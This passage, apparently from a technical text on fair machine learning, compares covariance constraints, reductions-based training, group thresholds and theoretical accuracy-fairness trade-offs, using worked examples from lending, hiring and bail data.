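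*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves a version of this for a lender's approval policies. With a penalty weight of zero, the lender follows its most profitable policy, and as the weight grows without limit, the policy approaches exact parity. How quickly a model approaches parity depends on the form of the penalty. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) finds that, in models that predict a number, a squared penalty shrinks the gap between two matched predictions by a factor of 1 + λa, where λ is the penalty weight and a depends on the data. If a is 1, a weight of 9 leaves a tenth of the gap and a weight of 99 leaves a hundredth, but no finite weight removes it. A penalty on the absolute covariance can bring the covariance to exactly zero at a finite weight.

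### Experiments on the Adult and Bank data

Zafar and colleagues tested the constraint on two datasets, treating the recorded labels as correct. The Adult dataset covered 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The Bank dataset covered 41,188 bank clients, and the task was to predict whether a client would subscribe to a term deposit. Its sensitive attribute was age, with clients aged 25 to 60 in one group and everybody else in the other. The researchers trained logistic regressions and support vector machines, another kind of classifier with a linear boundary, on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times.

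They compared their method with Kamishima's prejudice remover and with *preferential sampling*, Kamiran and Calders's resampling method. The covariance constraint was slightly more accurate than the prejudice remover on the Adult data and slightly less accurate on the Bank data. This is a good result for the constraint, since it was group-blind and the prejudice remover was not. Preferential sampling did worst and never satisfied the 80% rule.

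On the Adult data, all the methods moved some men from the positive to the negative class and some women the other way. But on the Bank data, they reached parity only by rejecting younger and older clients whom the ordinary classifier had selected, and they selected no additional clients aged 25 to 60.

The sizes of the groups explain this. Only 1,978 clients were outside the 25–60 range, and 34% of them subscribed, compared with 10% of the other 39,210. A bank with perfect predictions could equalise the selection rates by rejecting about 470 younger and older subscribers, or by selecting about 9,300 people aged 25 to 60 who would not subscribe. A program that minimises errors will do the first. *Leveling down in computer vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that fairness methods for image classifiers could even make performance worse for every group.

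Zafar and colleagues pointed out that a bank looking for customers would not want to reach parity by turning them away. They tried to prevent this with the second programme, adding a condition that nobody in the favoured group could lose a positive decision. The resulting classifiers selected more people from both groups but were less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

The method also works for sensitive attributes with more than two values. With race as the sensitive attribute on the Adult data, selection rates became nearly equal across all groups except the one recorded as "Other", with a modest loss of accuracy. The "Other" group had only 353 members, too few to estimate the covariance well.

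### Equal averages with unequal selection rates

Because the covariance compares averages, a small value doesn't guarantee similar selection rates, a weakness it shares with the original prejudice remover. Suppose four people in one group have distances of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four people in the other have +3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero. But the classifier selects 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, a ratio of 33%, which is far below the 80% rule's threshold.

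The covariance also does not depend on where the threshold lies. Adding 2 to every distance in this example leaves the covariance at zero, but the classifier then selects 75% of the first group and all of the second, reversing which group has the higher selection rate.

Zafar and colleagues made the reverse claim, that if a classifier has equal selection rates, the covariance will be approximately zero in a large enough training set. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) repeated this almost word for word in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification*, which applied the same constraint to image classifiers that learn from a few examples. The claim is false in general. If one group has distances of +3 and −1 and the other has +1 and −1, the classifier selects half of each group, but the average distances are 1 and 0 and the covariance is 0.25. A training set made of a million copies of these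 four people would have the same covariance. The claim does hold if the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, because equal selection rates then imply equal averages.

A classifier can pass the covariance test while treating the groups very differently, and the test can also reject fair classifiers that might have been more accurate.

### How often the covariance fails on real data

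In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found both problems in real data. They trained group-blind classifiers with a covariance limit of zero and measured the actual selection gap on new cases. They also tested their own method, SearchFair. The table shows some of their results for demographic parity. In the CelebA task, the classifier uses 38 descriptions of a celebrity's photograph to predict whether the person is smiling, and the sensitive attribute is sex. The "flexible" models can have curved decision boundaries.

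| Data and model | Method | Gap in average scores | Selection gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 84% |
| CelebA, linear | Covariance limit | 0.02 | 0.21 | 84% |
| CelebA, linear | SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 81% |
| Adult, flexible | No constraint | 0.52 | 0.21 | 82% |
| Adult, flexible | Covariance limit | 0.02 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Adult, flexible | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.01 | 76% |
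| Dutch, flexible | No constraint | 0.50 | 0.16 | 81% |
| Dutch, flexible | Covariance limit | 0.07 | 0.13 | 80% |
| Dutch, flexible | SearchFair | 0.03 | 0.02 | 77% |

On CelebA, the covariance limit almost eliminated the gap in average scores but hardly changed the selection gap. SearchFair did the opposite, which is a counterexample to the claim that equal selection rates bring the covariance close to zero.

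A flexible model can satisfy the covariance limit by changing a few people's scores by large amounts, which changes few decisions. In a group of 100 people, for example, lowering one person's score by 100 lowers the group's average by 1 but changes at most one decision. A linear model can't make such isolated changes because adjusting it shifts many people's scores at once. On the Dutch data, the limit cut the gap to 0.03 with a linear model but only to 0.13 with a flexible one.

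The way Lohaus and colleagues tuned the models also contributed, because they chose the settings that gave each method the highest accuracy and expected the constraint to ensure fairness. When they took the selection gap into account in choosing settings, the covariance limit usually worked about as well as SearchFair, although it still failed for linear models on CelebA. A developer who measures selection rates during tuning can therefore avoid most of these failures.

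SearchFair adds a penalty that pushes against whichever group the ordinary classifier favours. A small weight on the penalty leaves that group ahead, while a large enough weight puts the other group ahead. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap between the groups' selection rates changes continuously between these extremes, so some weight must make it zero. SearchFair finds that weight by repeatedly halving the interval, measuring the gap in the classifier's actual decisions each time.

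The proof guarantees parity, up to sampling error, but not a useful classifier. SearchFair's 76% accuracy on the Adult data is no better than predicting a low income for everyone. Linear models trained under the covariance limit ended up making that same prediction for everyone. Higher accuracy is possible under demographic parity on the Adult data, since the group thresholds that Kamishima and colleagues tested in 2017 closed the gap and were 84% accurate. But those thresholds used each person's sex, and Lohaus and colleagues had also dropped several informative features, including capital gains, from their data.

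### Equalising error rates

If a bank's records reliably show who repaid, it may care more about equal error rates than equal selection rates. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) called unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment" in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. Making false negative rates equal across groups gives equal opportunity, and making false positive rates equal as well gives equalised odds.

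They adapted the covariance by counting only mistakes. With labels written as y = +1 or −1, they replaced the distance d(x) with

g = min(0, y × d(x))

For a correct decision, y and d(x) have the same sign, so g is zero. For a mistake, g is negative, and it becomes more negative the further the person is from the boundary. Setting g to zero for everyone with a positive label limits the measure to false positives. The covariance between g and group membership roughly measures how unequally the mistakes are distributed between groups.

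Their printed formula averages g over everyone in a group, including people who can't be false positives because their label is positive. When base rates differ, two groups with equal false positive rates can therefore have different averages. Lohaus and colleagues' restatement of the method avoids this problem because it applies the formula only to people with the relevant label.

The new constraint is not convex, but it can be written as the difference between two convex functions. Zafar and colleagues solved the resulting optimization problem with a heuristic designed for such problems. It usually works well but may miss the best solution.

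The experiment used COMPAS data on 5,278 defendants to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Race was an input to every model. Each gap in the table is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66.8% | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Constraints on both error rates | 66.1% | 0.03 | −0.11 |
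| Hardt's group thresholds, both error rates | 64.5% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hardt's group thresholds, false positives only | 65.9% | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The constraints seem to reduce accuracy less than group thresholds aimed at both error rates, but they left more of the false negative gap. Thresholds aimed only at false positives gave similar gaps and accuracy to the constraints, so these results don't show that either method is better. Zafar and colleagues blamed the remaining gaps on the small training set of 2,639 people.

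Equalising one error rate across groups can widen the gap in the other. In one artificial dataset, both error rates were higher for the same group, with gaps of 0.25 for false positives and 0.14 for false negatives. Training a model to equalise false negatives, without using group membership to make predictions, reduced that gap to 0.04 but raised the false positive gap to 0.55. Constraining both rates closed the false positive gap and left a false negative gap of 0.06, but accuracy fell from 80% to 69%.

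### Fair training as a game

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set limits on the actual decisions instead of using distances. Their method works with any learning algorithm that accepts a different weight for each training record, and it covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and several other criteria.

For demographic parity, the developer chooses a tolerance ε and requires each group's selection rate to be within ε of the overall rate. This gives two inequalities for each group, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Each inequality k gets its own Lagrange multiplier λ_k, and the program works with the total

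error + Σ λ_k × (violation_k − ε)

The program treats this total as the payoff in a game between two of its own parts. One part, the learner, chooses a classifier to make the total small. The other raises the multipliers on the inequalities that the classifier violates, to make the total large. A cap on the sum of the multipliers keeps them from growing without limit.

The learner solves an ordinary training problem with an adjusted loss. Suppose half the loan applicants are in group A and half in group B, and the lender approves too many people from group A. Each group's two multipliers combine into one net multiplier, say 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The training loss added by approving someone is their group's net multiplier divided by the group's share of the population, minus the sum of both groups' net multipliers. That sum is zero here, so the added loss is 0.2 for group A and −0.2 for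 group B.

| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Equivalent training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 1 | 0.2 | "Repaid", weight 0.8 |
| A, would default | 0 | 1.2 | "Defaulted", weight 1.2 |
| B, would repay | 1 | −0.2 | "Repaid", weight 1.2 |
| B, would default | 0 | 0.8 | "Defaulted", weight 0.8 |

The program repeats the following steps:

1. The learner trains a classifier on the weighted records. In the first round, the multipliers cancel out, so this is the ordinary classifier.
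2. The program measures how far the new classifier violates each inequality.
3. The second player raises the multipliers on the violated inequalities relative to the others, and the next round begins with new weights.

A single round can overshoot and favour the other group, so the program averages over all the rounds. It stops when neither player could improve its result by more than a small amount set in advance. It then outputs a *randomised classifier*, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each case and uses its decision.

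Randomising between classifiers can meet a target that no single classifier meets. If one classifier approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and another approves 40% and 50%, using the first for a quarter of cases and the second for the rest approves 45% of each group. But two identical applicants can then get different decisions by chance. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the best single classifier. It performed almost as well on new data, but the grid becomes too large when there are more than a few groups. With four groups, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

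Agarwal and colleagues proved that the randomised classifier comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraints for the type of model the developer has chosen. The remaining unfairness typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training records in each group, so small groups have weaker protection. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, but real learners such as logistic regression only approximate it. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) found in *Through the Data Management Lens* that methods applied before or during training often miss their fairness targets when the training data contain errors.

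The tolerance ε limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so one group can be ε above it and another ε below. The gap between two groups can therefore be twice the number the user enters, as Defrance and colleagues note for the version in the AIF360 toolkit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the Adult, COMPAS, Law School and Dutch data. They measured accuracy against the recorded labels and let every model use the sensitive attribute. The method matched or beat group thresholds for both demographic parity and equalised odds. For demographic parity, it also matched or beat two methods that change the training data. Nearly all the methods removed much of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

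Later methods build on the same idea. *FairGrad* (2022), for instance, reweights the groups while a model trains by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks.

### Can a group-blind model discriminate through proxies?

The game also shows how a group-blind model makes decisions fairer between groups. If the learner in the loan example can use group membership, the costs lead it to approve people in group A whose chance of repaying is above 60%, and people in group B whose chance is above 40%. A group-blind learner has only the other features to go by. If those make someone 80% likely to belong to group A, their threshold is 56%, whichever group they are really in. A member of group B who resembles a typical member of group A therefore faces a higher threshold than before.

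Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) made this their central objection to group-blind fair training in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* People want such models largely for legal reasons. US employment law, as they described it, distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, which includes basing decisions on a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact*, where an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group without justification. Using sex as a model input risks disparate treatment, but merely leaving it out risks disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues hoped that group-blind fair training would avoid both. A group-blind model also works where the decision maker doesn't know people's groups, for example because of privacy rules.

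Lipton and colleagues replied that disparate treatment also includes intentional discrimination through proxies. If the other features completely reveal a person's group, a flexible enough model can reproduce any rule that uses the group directly. They saw little reason for the law to treat the model and the rule differently. Developers would also have an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome, since these make parity easier to reach.

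Lipton and colleagues illustrated the problem with an invented hiring dataset of 2,000 people. Past employers had hired purely on work experience, and men had more of it on average. Women had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. When the researchers trained a classifier with Zafar's covariance constraint, the classifier brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by rewarding long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience went from hired to rejected, and several long-haired men with less experience went from rejected to hired.

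A more realistic test used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues introduced discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections, then trained models on the altered labels. The other features revealed little about an applicant's sex, but the constraint still made the model use that little information. The constraint changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women.

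Five out of 43 is a much milder result than the hiring example suggests, because most of those who lost a place were men. But the weak proxies also meant that the constraint could raise the ratio of women's to men's admission rates only from 71.4% to 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, again using the recorded labels. The ratios in the table compare selection rates between two groups, defined by sex for Income (a version of the Adult data) and Credit, and by marital status for the rest. The last column gives the ratio that group thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the covariance constraint.

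| Dataset | No constraint: accuracy, ratio | Covariance constraint: accuracy, ratio | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100% |
| Credit | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100% |

Group thresholds came closer to parity on every dataset, which fits a theorem that they are the most accurate way to reach a given pair of selection rates. But it is uncertain how large their advantage is. On the Income data, the constraint made the ratio slightly worse, although Zafar and colleagues had reached a ratio of 100% with the same method on the Adult training data. On the Credit data, it lowered both accuracy and fairness. The covariance proxy, or how Lipton and colleagues ran the code, probably explains these results better than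 group-blindness does.

The complaint about ranking doesn't depend on these numbers. With group thresholds, a more promising applicant never loses out to a less promising one from the same group, but a group-blind model trained for parity can reverse their order because one of them looks more like a member of the other group. Lipton and colleagues described the legal status of explicitly treating groups differently, as group thresholds do, as a matter of debate.

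## What theory says about the accuracy cost

When a fair classifier is less accurate than an ordinary one, the fairness criterion may require the loss, or the training method may have caused it, as happened with the prejudice remover. Theorems about the best possible classifier help to tell which. Some give a minimum number of errors that any method must make. Others describe the most accurate classifier that satisfies a criterion, so that real methods can be compared with it.

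### A lower bound from base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that a classifier satisfying demographic parity must make errors whenever the two groups' base rates differ. Let b_A and b_B be the groups' base rates, e_A and e_B their error rates, and r their shared selection rate.

A group's selection rate equals its base rate, minus the share of the group wrongly refused, plus the share wrongly approved. The distance between the base rate and r is therefore the difference between the two kinds of error. This can't be larger than their sum, which is the group's error rate:

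|b_A − r| ≤ e_A and |b_B − r| ≤ e_B

The distance from b_A to r plus the distance from r to b_B is at least the distance from b_A to b_B, so

e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − r| + |r − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|

In the example of the 200 loan applicants, the base rates are 60% and 30%, so under full parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15% or more. Each group has 100 people, which is why full parity required at least 30 errors.

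The proof doesn't depend on the features, the learning method or whether the classifier may use the group. It also covers neural networks that learn internal representations that hide each person's group, which were Zhao and Gordon's main interest. For approximate parity, where the selection rates may differ by up to δ, the same argument shows that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least |b_A − b_B| − δ. A lender who allows a gap of 12 points must make at least 18 errors, the same number as the lender who approved 18 extra people in group B.

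The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes, but overall accuracy gives the smaller group less weight. A classifier can therefore keep overall accuracy high by making all the necessary errors in the smaller group. In the Bank data, a perfect forecaster would need to make about 470 errors to reach parity. That is only about 1% of all decisions, but if all the errors were in the smaller age group, they would affect about a quarter of it.

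The bound also applies to total errors, not to the errors that fairness adds. About a third of the people in the Adult data are women, and the base rates of men and women differ by 19 points, so parity requires errors on at least about 6% of people. The group thresholds that Kamishima and colleagues tested reached parity with errors on 16%, but ordinary logistic regression already made errors on 14%. When a classifier is far from perfect, the bound is therefore little help in estimating how many errors parity adds.

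### Why equal opportunity can cost nothing

The bound does not apply to a perfect classifier under equal opportunity, because that criterion compares only people with a positive true label. As the loan example showed, a perfect classifier satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds however many repayers each group contains.

An imperfect classifier may still lose accuracy. If repayers in group B tend to have lower scores than repayers in group A, a common threshold rejects a larger share of them. To close the gap, the lender has to move away from the most accurate threshold. This loss falls to zero as predictions approach perfection. Under demographic parity, the error rate can't fall below the base-rate bound, however good the predictions are.

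### The best classifier when the group is known

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability p of repaying. Refusing an applicant causes p expected errors and approving causes 1 − p, so approving instead of refusing changes expected errors by 1 − 2p. Without a fairness constraint, the lender minimizes expected errors by following the usual rule of approving applicants with p above 1/2.

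To narrow the selection gap, the lender can add a penalty of λ × (selection rate in A − selection rate in B) to the overall error rate, assuming that group A is ahead. Let q_A and q_B be the groups' shares of the population. Approving someone in a small group moves that group's selection rate more than approving someone in a large group, so the effect on the penalty is λ divided by the group's share. Approval now changes the total by

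1 − 2p + λ/q_A for someone in group A

1 − 2p − λ/q_B for someone in group B

The lender should approve when the change is negative:

Group A: p > 1/2 + λ/(2q_A)

Group B: p > 1/2 − λ/(2q_B)

With equal groups and a multiplier λ of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, as in the example of Agarwal's method. No other rule has a lower penalised total, because the error rate and the gap are both sums over individuals and the lender has made the best choice for each one. The lender then raises λ until the gap falls to the limit. Because the resulting thresholds minimise the penalised total, they give the most accurate group-aware classifier at that level of unfairness. If many applicants score exactly at a threshold, the lender may have to approve some of them at random.

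The multiplier λ is again the accuracy lost for each further point by which the gap narrows. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4 and each group has 100 members, refusing one more borderline applicant in group A narrows the gap by one point. This adds 0.2 expected errors across 200 decisions, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so λ is 0.1. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, prove that λ need not exceed the larger group's share of the population. For two equal groups, narrowing the gap by one point therefore lowers accuracy by at most half a point, which is the rate at which the lender with flawless forecasts lost accuracy.

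For equal opportunity, the shift takes a different form. Approving an applicant raises the group's true positive rate only if that person would repay, so the effect on the penalty is proportional to p. If m_A is the share of the whole population that is in group A and would repay, and m_B is the same for group B, the thresholds become

Group A: p > 1 / (2 − λ/m_A)

Group B: p > 1 / (2 + λ/m_B)

In the loan example, m_A is 0.30 and m_B is 0.15. A multiplier of 0.03 gives thresholds of about 0.53 and 0.45. If every probability were exactly 0 or 1, this shift would not change any decisions.

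### The best group-blind classifier

A group-blind lender can't apply two thresholds, but the applicant's features may show which group they probably belong to. Let π be the probability, given those features, that the applicant is in group A. Averaging the two effects on the penalty by this probability gives a threshold for demographic parity of

1/2 + λ(π − q_A) / (2 q_A q_B)

Menon and Williamson derived this rule with a different scale for the multiplier. Someone whose features don't indicate their group has π = q_A and keeps the ordinary threshold of 1/2. With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, a person who is 80% likely to be in group A gets a threshold of 0.56, the same as under Agarwal's method.

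The formula confirms part of Lipton and colleagues' criticism of group-blind training. Even the most accurate group-blind classifier under demographic parity treats people according to how much they resemble each group. Better optimisation can't change this behaviour, but it can prevent the failures that Zafar's covariance constraint produced on some datasets.

### How the cost depends on the data

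Changing a person's decision from the most accurate one adds |2p − 1| expected errors, where p is the probability of a positive outcome given that person's features, so changes add the fewest errors when p is near 1/2. The loss of accuracy is the average of this quantity over the population, counting zero for everyone whose decision stays the same. Menon and Williamson used this to show that the loss depends on how the features' information about the outcome aligns with their information about the group.

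Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, and a lender sees only each applicant's occupation and postcode. Occupation predicts repayment and is unrelated to group, while postcode reveals group but is irrelevant to repayment. The most accurate rule uses only occupation, so it already selects the same share of each group. Requiring parity therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the lender could easily guess each applicant's group from their postcode.

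Suppose that postcode is the only useful feature and predicts both repayment and group membership. In the north, 90% of applicants repay, and in the south 10% do. The north is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Approving only northerners is 90% accurate but leaves a 60-point gap in approval rates between the groups. A group-blind lender can close the gap only by approving the same share of applicants from both postcodes, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A group-aware lender could instead close it by refusing enough northerners in group A, which keeps accuracy at 66%.

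Menon and Williamson also proved that each time the limit on the difference between groups' selection rates tightens by the same amount, accuracy falls by at least as much as it did the time before. Their proof does not cover the ratio of selection rates, which the 80% rule uses.

### Does fairness have to enter during training?

A lender with good enough probability estimates does not need a fairness penalty or constraint during training. If it is group-aware, it can train an ordinary model to estimate p and then choose the thresholds. If it is group-blind, it can train a second model to estimate π and combine the two estimates. Menon and Williamson tried this with a pair of logistic regressions on German credit records, where the sensitive attribute was whether a person was over 25. They measured unfairness by the selection gap, and error by the average of the error rates for recorded good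 and bad outcomes. Their method was generally competitive with Zafar's constraint and had lower error at the fairest settings. They could also change λ without retraining either model.

The argument fails when the trained model outputs only decisions, as Woodworth and colleagues showed for equalised odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, and 90 would repay in group A but only 10 in group B. A credit check correctly classifies 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters in each group.

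| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, passes the check | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| A, fails the check | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| B, passes the check | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| B, fails the check | 2 | 72 | 3% |

The most accurate rule approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which is right for 90% of people. If the trained model outputs only these decisions, a later correction cannot distinguish between members of the same group. It can satisfy equalised odds only by approving both groups at the same rate, which gives 50% accuracy. But following the credit check would satisfy equalised odds with 80% accuracy.

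A model that outputs the four probabilities avoids the problem. Thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B reproduce the credit check exactly.

Probabilities can also fail if the model is too simple. Suppose the lender's model can use only one feature. With ordinary training, it would use group membership and give everyone in group A a probability of 90% and everyone in group B 10%. Both figures are correct on average, but the lender again can't use them to tell people within a group apart. With training under a fairness constraint, the model would use the credit check instead.

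Woodworth and colleagues argued that finding the best classifier under equalised odds is computationally intractable in general, and they proposed a looser, tractable criterion. Training under a constraint therefore makes the most sense when the model is restricted or its scores are poor, provided the training algorithm can solve the constrained problem well.

### Thresholds in bail decisions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied the threshold argument to bail in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They considered a judge who detains defendants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm. Without a fairness constraint, the judge does best by detaining everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. If the judge must equalise detention rates or false positive rates across races, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each race.

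They estimated the consequences using data from Broward County, with arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. Every rule detained 30% of defendants. The table compares the constrained rules with the single threshold. Detained people are classed as low risk if the single threshold would have released them.

| Constraint across races | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Low-risk share of those detained |
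|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates at the same number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

These percentages are not losses of accuracy. A 9% increase in violent crime is relative to the amount committed under the single threshold, and the share of correct decisions could change by much less. The estimates also rely on arrests to measure crime. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the estimated risks are wrong and a single threshold on them is no longer the safest rule.

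The authors also saw a legal and ethical problem with separate thresholds, under which a judge could detain one defendant and release another with the same estimated risk because of their race. A single threshold avoids this but allows detention rates to differ between races.

### Several attributes and several classes

Real populations have more than two groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the threshold rule to combinations of attributes such as race and sex. A group-aware classifier needs one threshold for each combination, while a group-blind classifier shifts each person's threshold by a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each group. For criteria such as equal opportunity, these are joint probabilities of a group and an outcome. The extension also covers equalised odds, using one set of multipliers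 for true positive rates and another for false positive rates.

Requiring equal selection rates by race and by sex separately is weaker than requiring them for every combination of the two. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white men and Black women, but only 40% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike, and the gap appears only when the four combinations are compared.

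Yang and colleagues used their formula to build two methods, one applied during training and the other after it. They tested both on the Adult and COMPAS data, measuring accuracy against the recorded labels. In most comparisons for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the two methods did better than older ones, especially when the models were group-blind. The training method often did better than the post-training method, particularly on COMPAS, although both aim at the same optimum. The difference between group-aware and group-blind models was also larger on COMPAS, which Yang and colleagues attributed to its smaller size. Group-blind rules need estimates of group membership as well as outcomes, and both are harder to estimate from few records.

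Some classifiers choose between more than two answers, such as approving a loan, refusing it or sending it to a human reviewer. An ordinary classifier picks the answer with the highest probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, showed that the best group-blind classifier adjusts the probabilities first and then picks the highest. For demographic parity, the adjusted score of answer i is

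P(Y = i | features) + Σ λ_{i,a} (1 − π_a / q_a)

where the sum runs over the groups a, π_a is the person's probability of belonging to group a, and q_a is the group's share of the population. There is one multiplier for every pair of answer and group. As in the two-class rule, the adjustment is zero for a person whose features reveal nothing about their group. Earlier derivations usually assumed that scores vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption by allowing the classifier to randomise between answers that tie for the highest score.

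### The frontier for equalised odds

The base-rate bound doesn't apply to equalised odds, so the cost of equalised odds depends more on what the features can predict. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studied this cost with mutual information instead of accuracy. Xu defines usefulness as the information a prediction carries about the true outcome, and unfairness as the information it carries about the group once the outcome is known. Unfairness is zero exactly when equalised odds holds.

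Xu proved that a decision maker can reach any point on the frontier, or get arbitrarily close to it, by choosing at random between at most two predictors and recording which one was used. With this randomisation, the frontier never gets less steep as unfairness approaches zero, so each further reduction in unfairness loses at least as much usefulness as the previous reduction of the same size.

Xu also found that a trade-off is unavoidable when every outcome occurs in every group and, among people with the same outcome, the features give no information about the group. In that case, a group-aware predictor that satisfies equalised odds can't be more useful than the best group-blind one. The credit check meets this condition because it works equally well in both groups. Adding group membership would improve the predictions but break equalised odds.

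Real features rarely meet the condition exactly, so Xu also trained neural networks with a penalty on the unfairness measure. On the Bank data, as the violation shrank, usefulness stayed near its maximum until the violation was very small, then dropped steeply. On the Adult data, predictions became more useful than those of the best group-blind model only when they violated equalised odds. A decision maker with data like the Bank records might reasonably accept a small violation rather than lose much of the predictions' usefulness by eliminating it.

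In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) reached the more optimistic conclusion that equalised odds has no inherent accuracy cost. They treated the true positive and true negative rates of two groups as four free numbers, and calculated which values give the highest accuracy for each permitted gap between the groups. They capped overall accuracy and each group's accuracy at the levels ordinary training had achieved. On the Adult, COMPAS and CelebA data, reducing the permitted gap barely lowered the highest achievable accuracy for equalised odds, but lowered it noticeably for demographic parity.

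The calculation can't support that inference, because it doesn't check whether any classifier could have the four rates it selects. Suppose an ordinary classifier is 80% accurate for group A and 85% accurate for group B, with base rates of 60% and 30%. A true positive rate of 73.3% and a true negative rate of 90% in both groups would give exactly the same accuracies:

Group A: 0.6 × 73.3% + 0.4 × 90% = 80%

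Group B: 0.3 × 73.3% + 0.7 × 90% = 85%

In theory, equalised odds can be met without losing accuracy. It leaves two rates to choose, the true and false positive rates shared by both groups, and each group's accuracy gives one equation for them. Whenever the solutions lie between 0 and 100%, the calculated frontier is flat, with no loss of accuracy. But this calculation does not account for what the features can predict. For example, they may not allow a true positive rate of 73.3% in group A without more false positives.

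Chai and colleagues also retrained the last layer of neural networks with a separate adjustment for each group. These results come from real classifiers scored against recorded labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under equalised odds | Accuracy under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Adult | 85.2% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% |

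The retrained networks still had selection gaps of 1 to 3 points. Under equalised odds, the sum of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates fell from between 21 and 39 points to between 1 and 3. Accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.7 points under equalised odds and by 1.3 to 1.5 under demographic parity. On each dataset, the difference between these two losses was smaller than the variation between runs. A separate formula, which assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread, gives an accuracy loss of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult when equalised odds holds exactly. Neither set of figures suggests that equalised odds left these models' accuracy unchanged.

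Chai and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, no useful classifier can exactly satisfy both equalised odds and equal selection rates. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f. A group with base rate b then has a selection rate of f + b(t − f). Two groups with different base rates can have equal selection rates only if t equals f, so the classifier must approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Such a classifier is no more accurate than the better of approving everyone and refusing everyone.

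### Estimating the best attainable curve

Developers would like to know how far their classifier is from the frontier. Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier from *soft labels*, which give each person's probability of a positive outcome instead of a yes or no. The method uses these probabilities and each person's group but none of the other features, and it doesn't require training a classifier.

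Suppose three applicants in group A have probabilities of repaying of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.3, and three in group B have 0.7, 0.35 and 0.2. With a common threshold of 0.5, the lender approves two people in group A and one in group B, and expects 1.7 errors out of 6, or 28.3%. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, so the lender approves one person in each group and expects 1.8 errors, or 30%. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points. Repeating the calculation for other values of λ traces the trade-off curve between accuracy and parity.

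Sharma and colleagues use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds and another to estimate the errors and the gap. They search for a suitable λ by repeatedly halving an interval. Their printed algorithm keeps the wrong half when the gap is still too large, so an implementation needs to reverse that step. They proved that for any λ fixed in advance, the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. The proof doesn't fully cover the halving search, because the search chooses λ from the same data.

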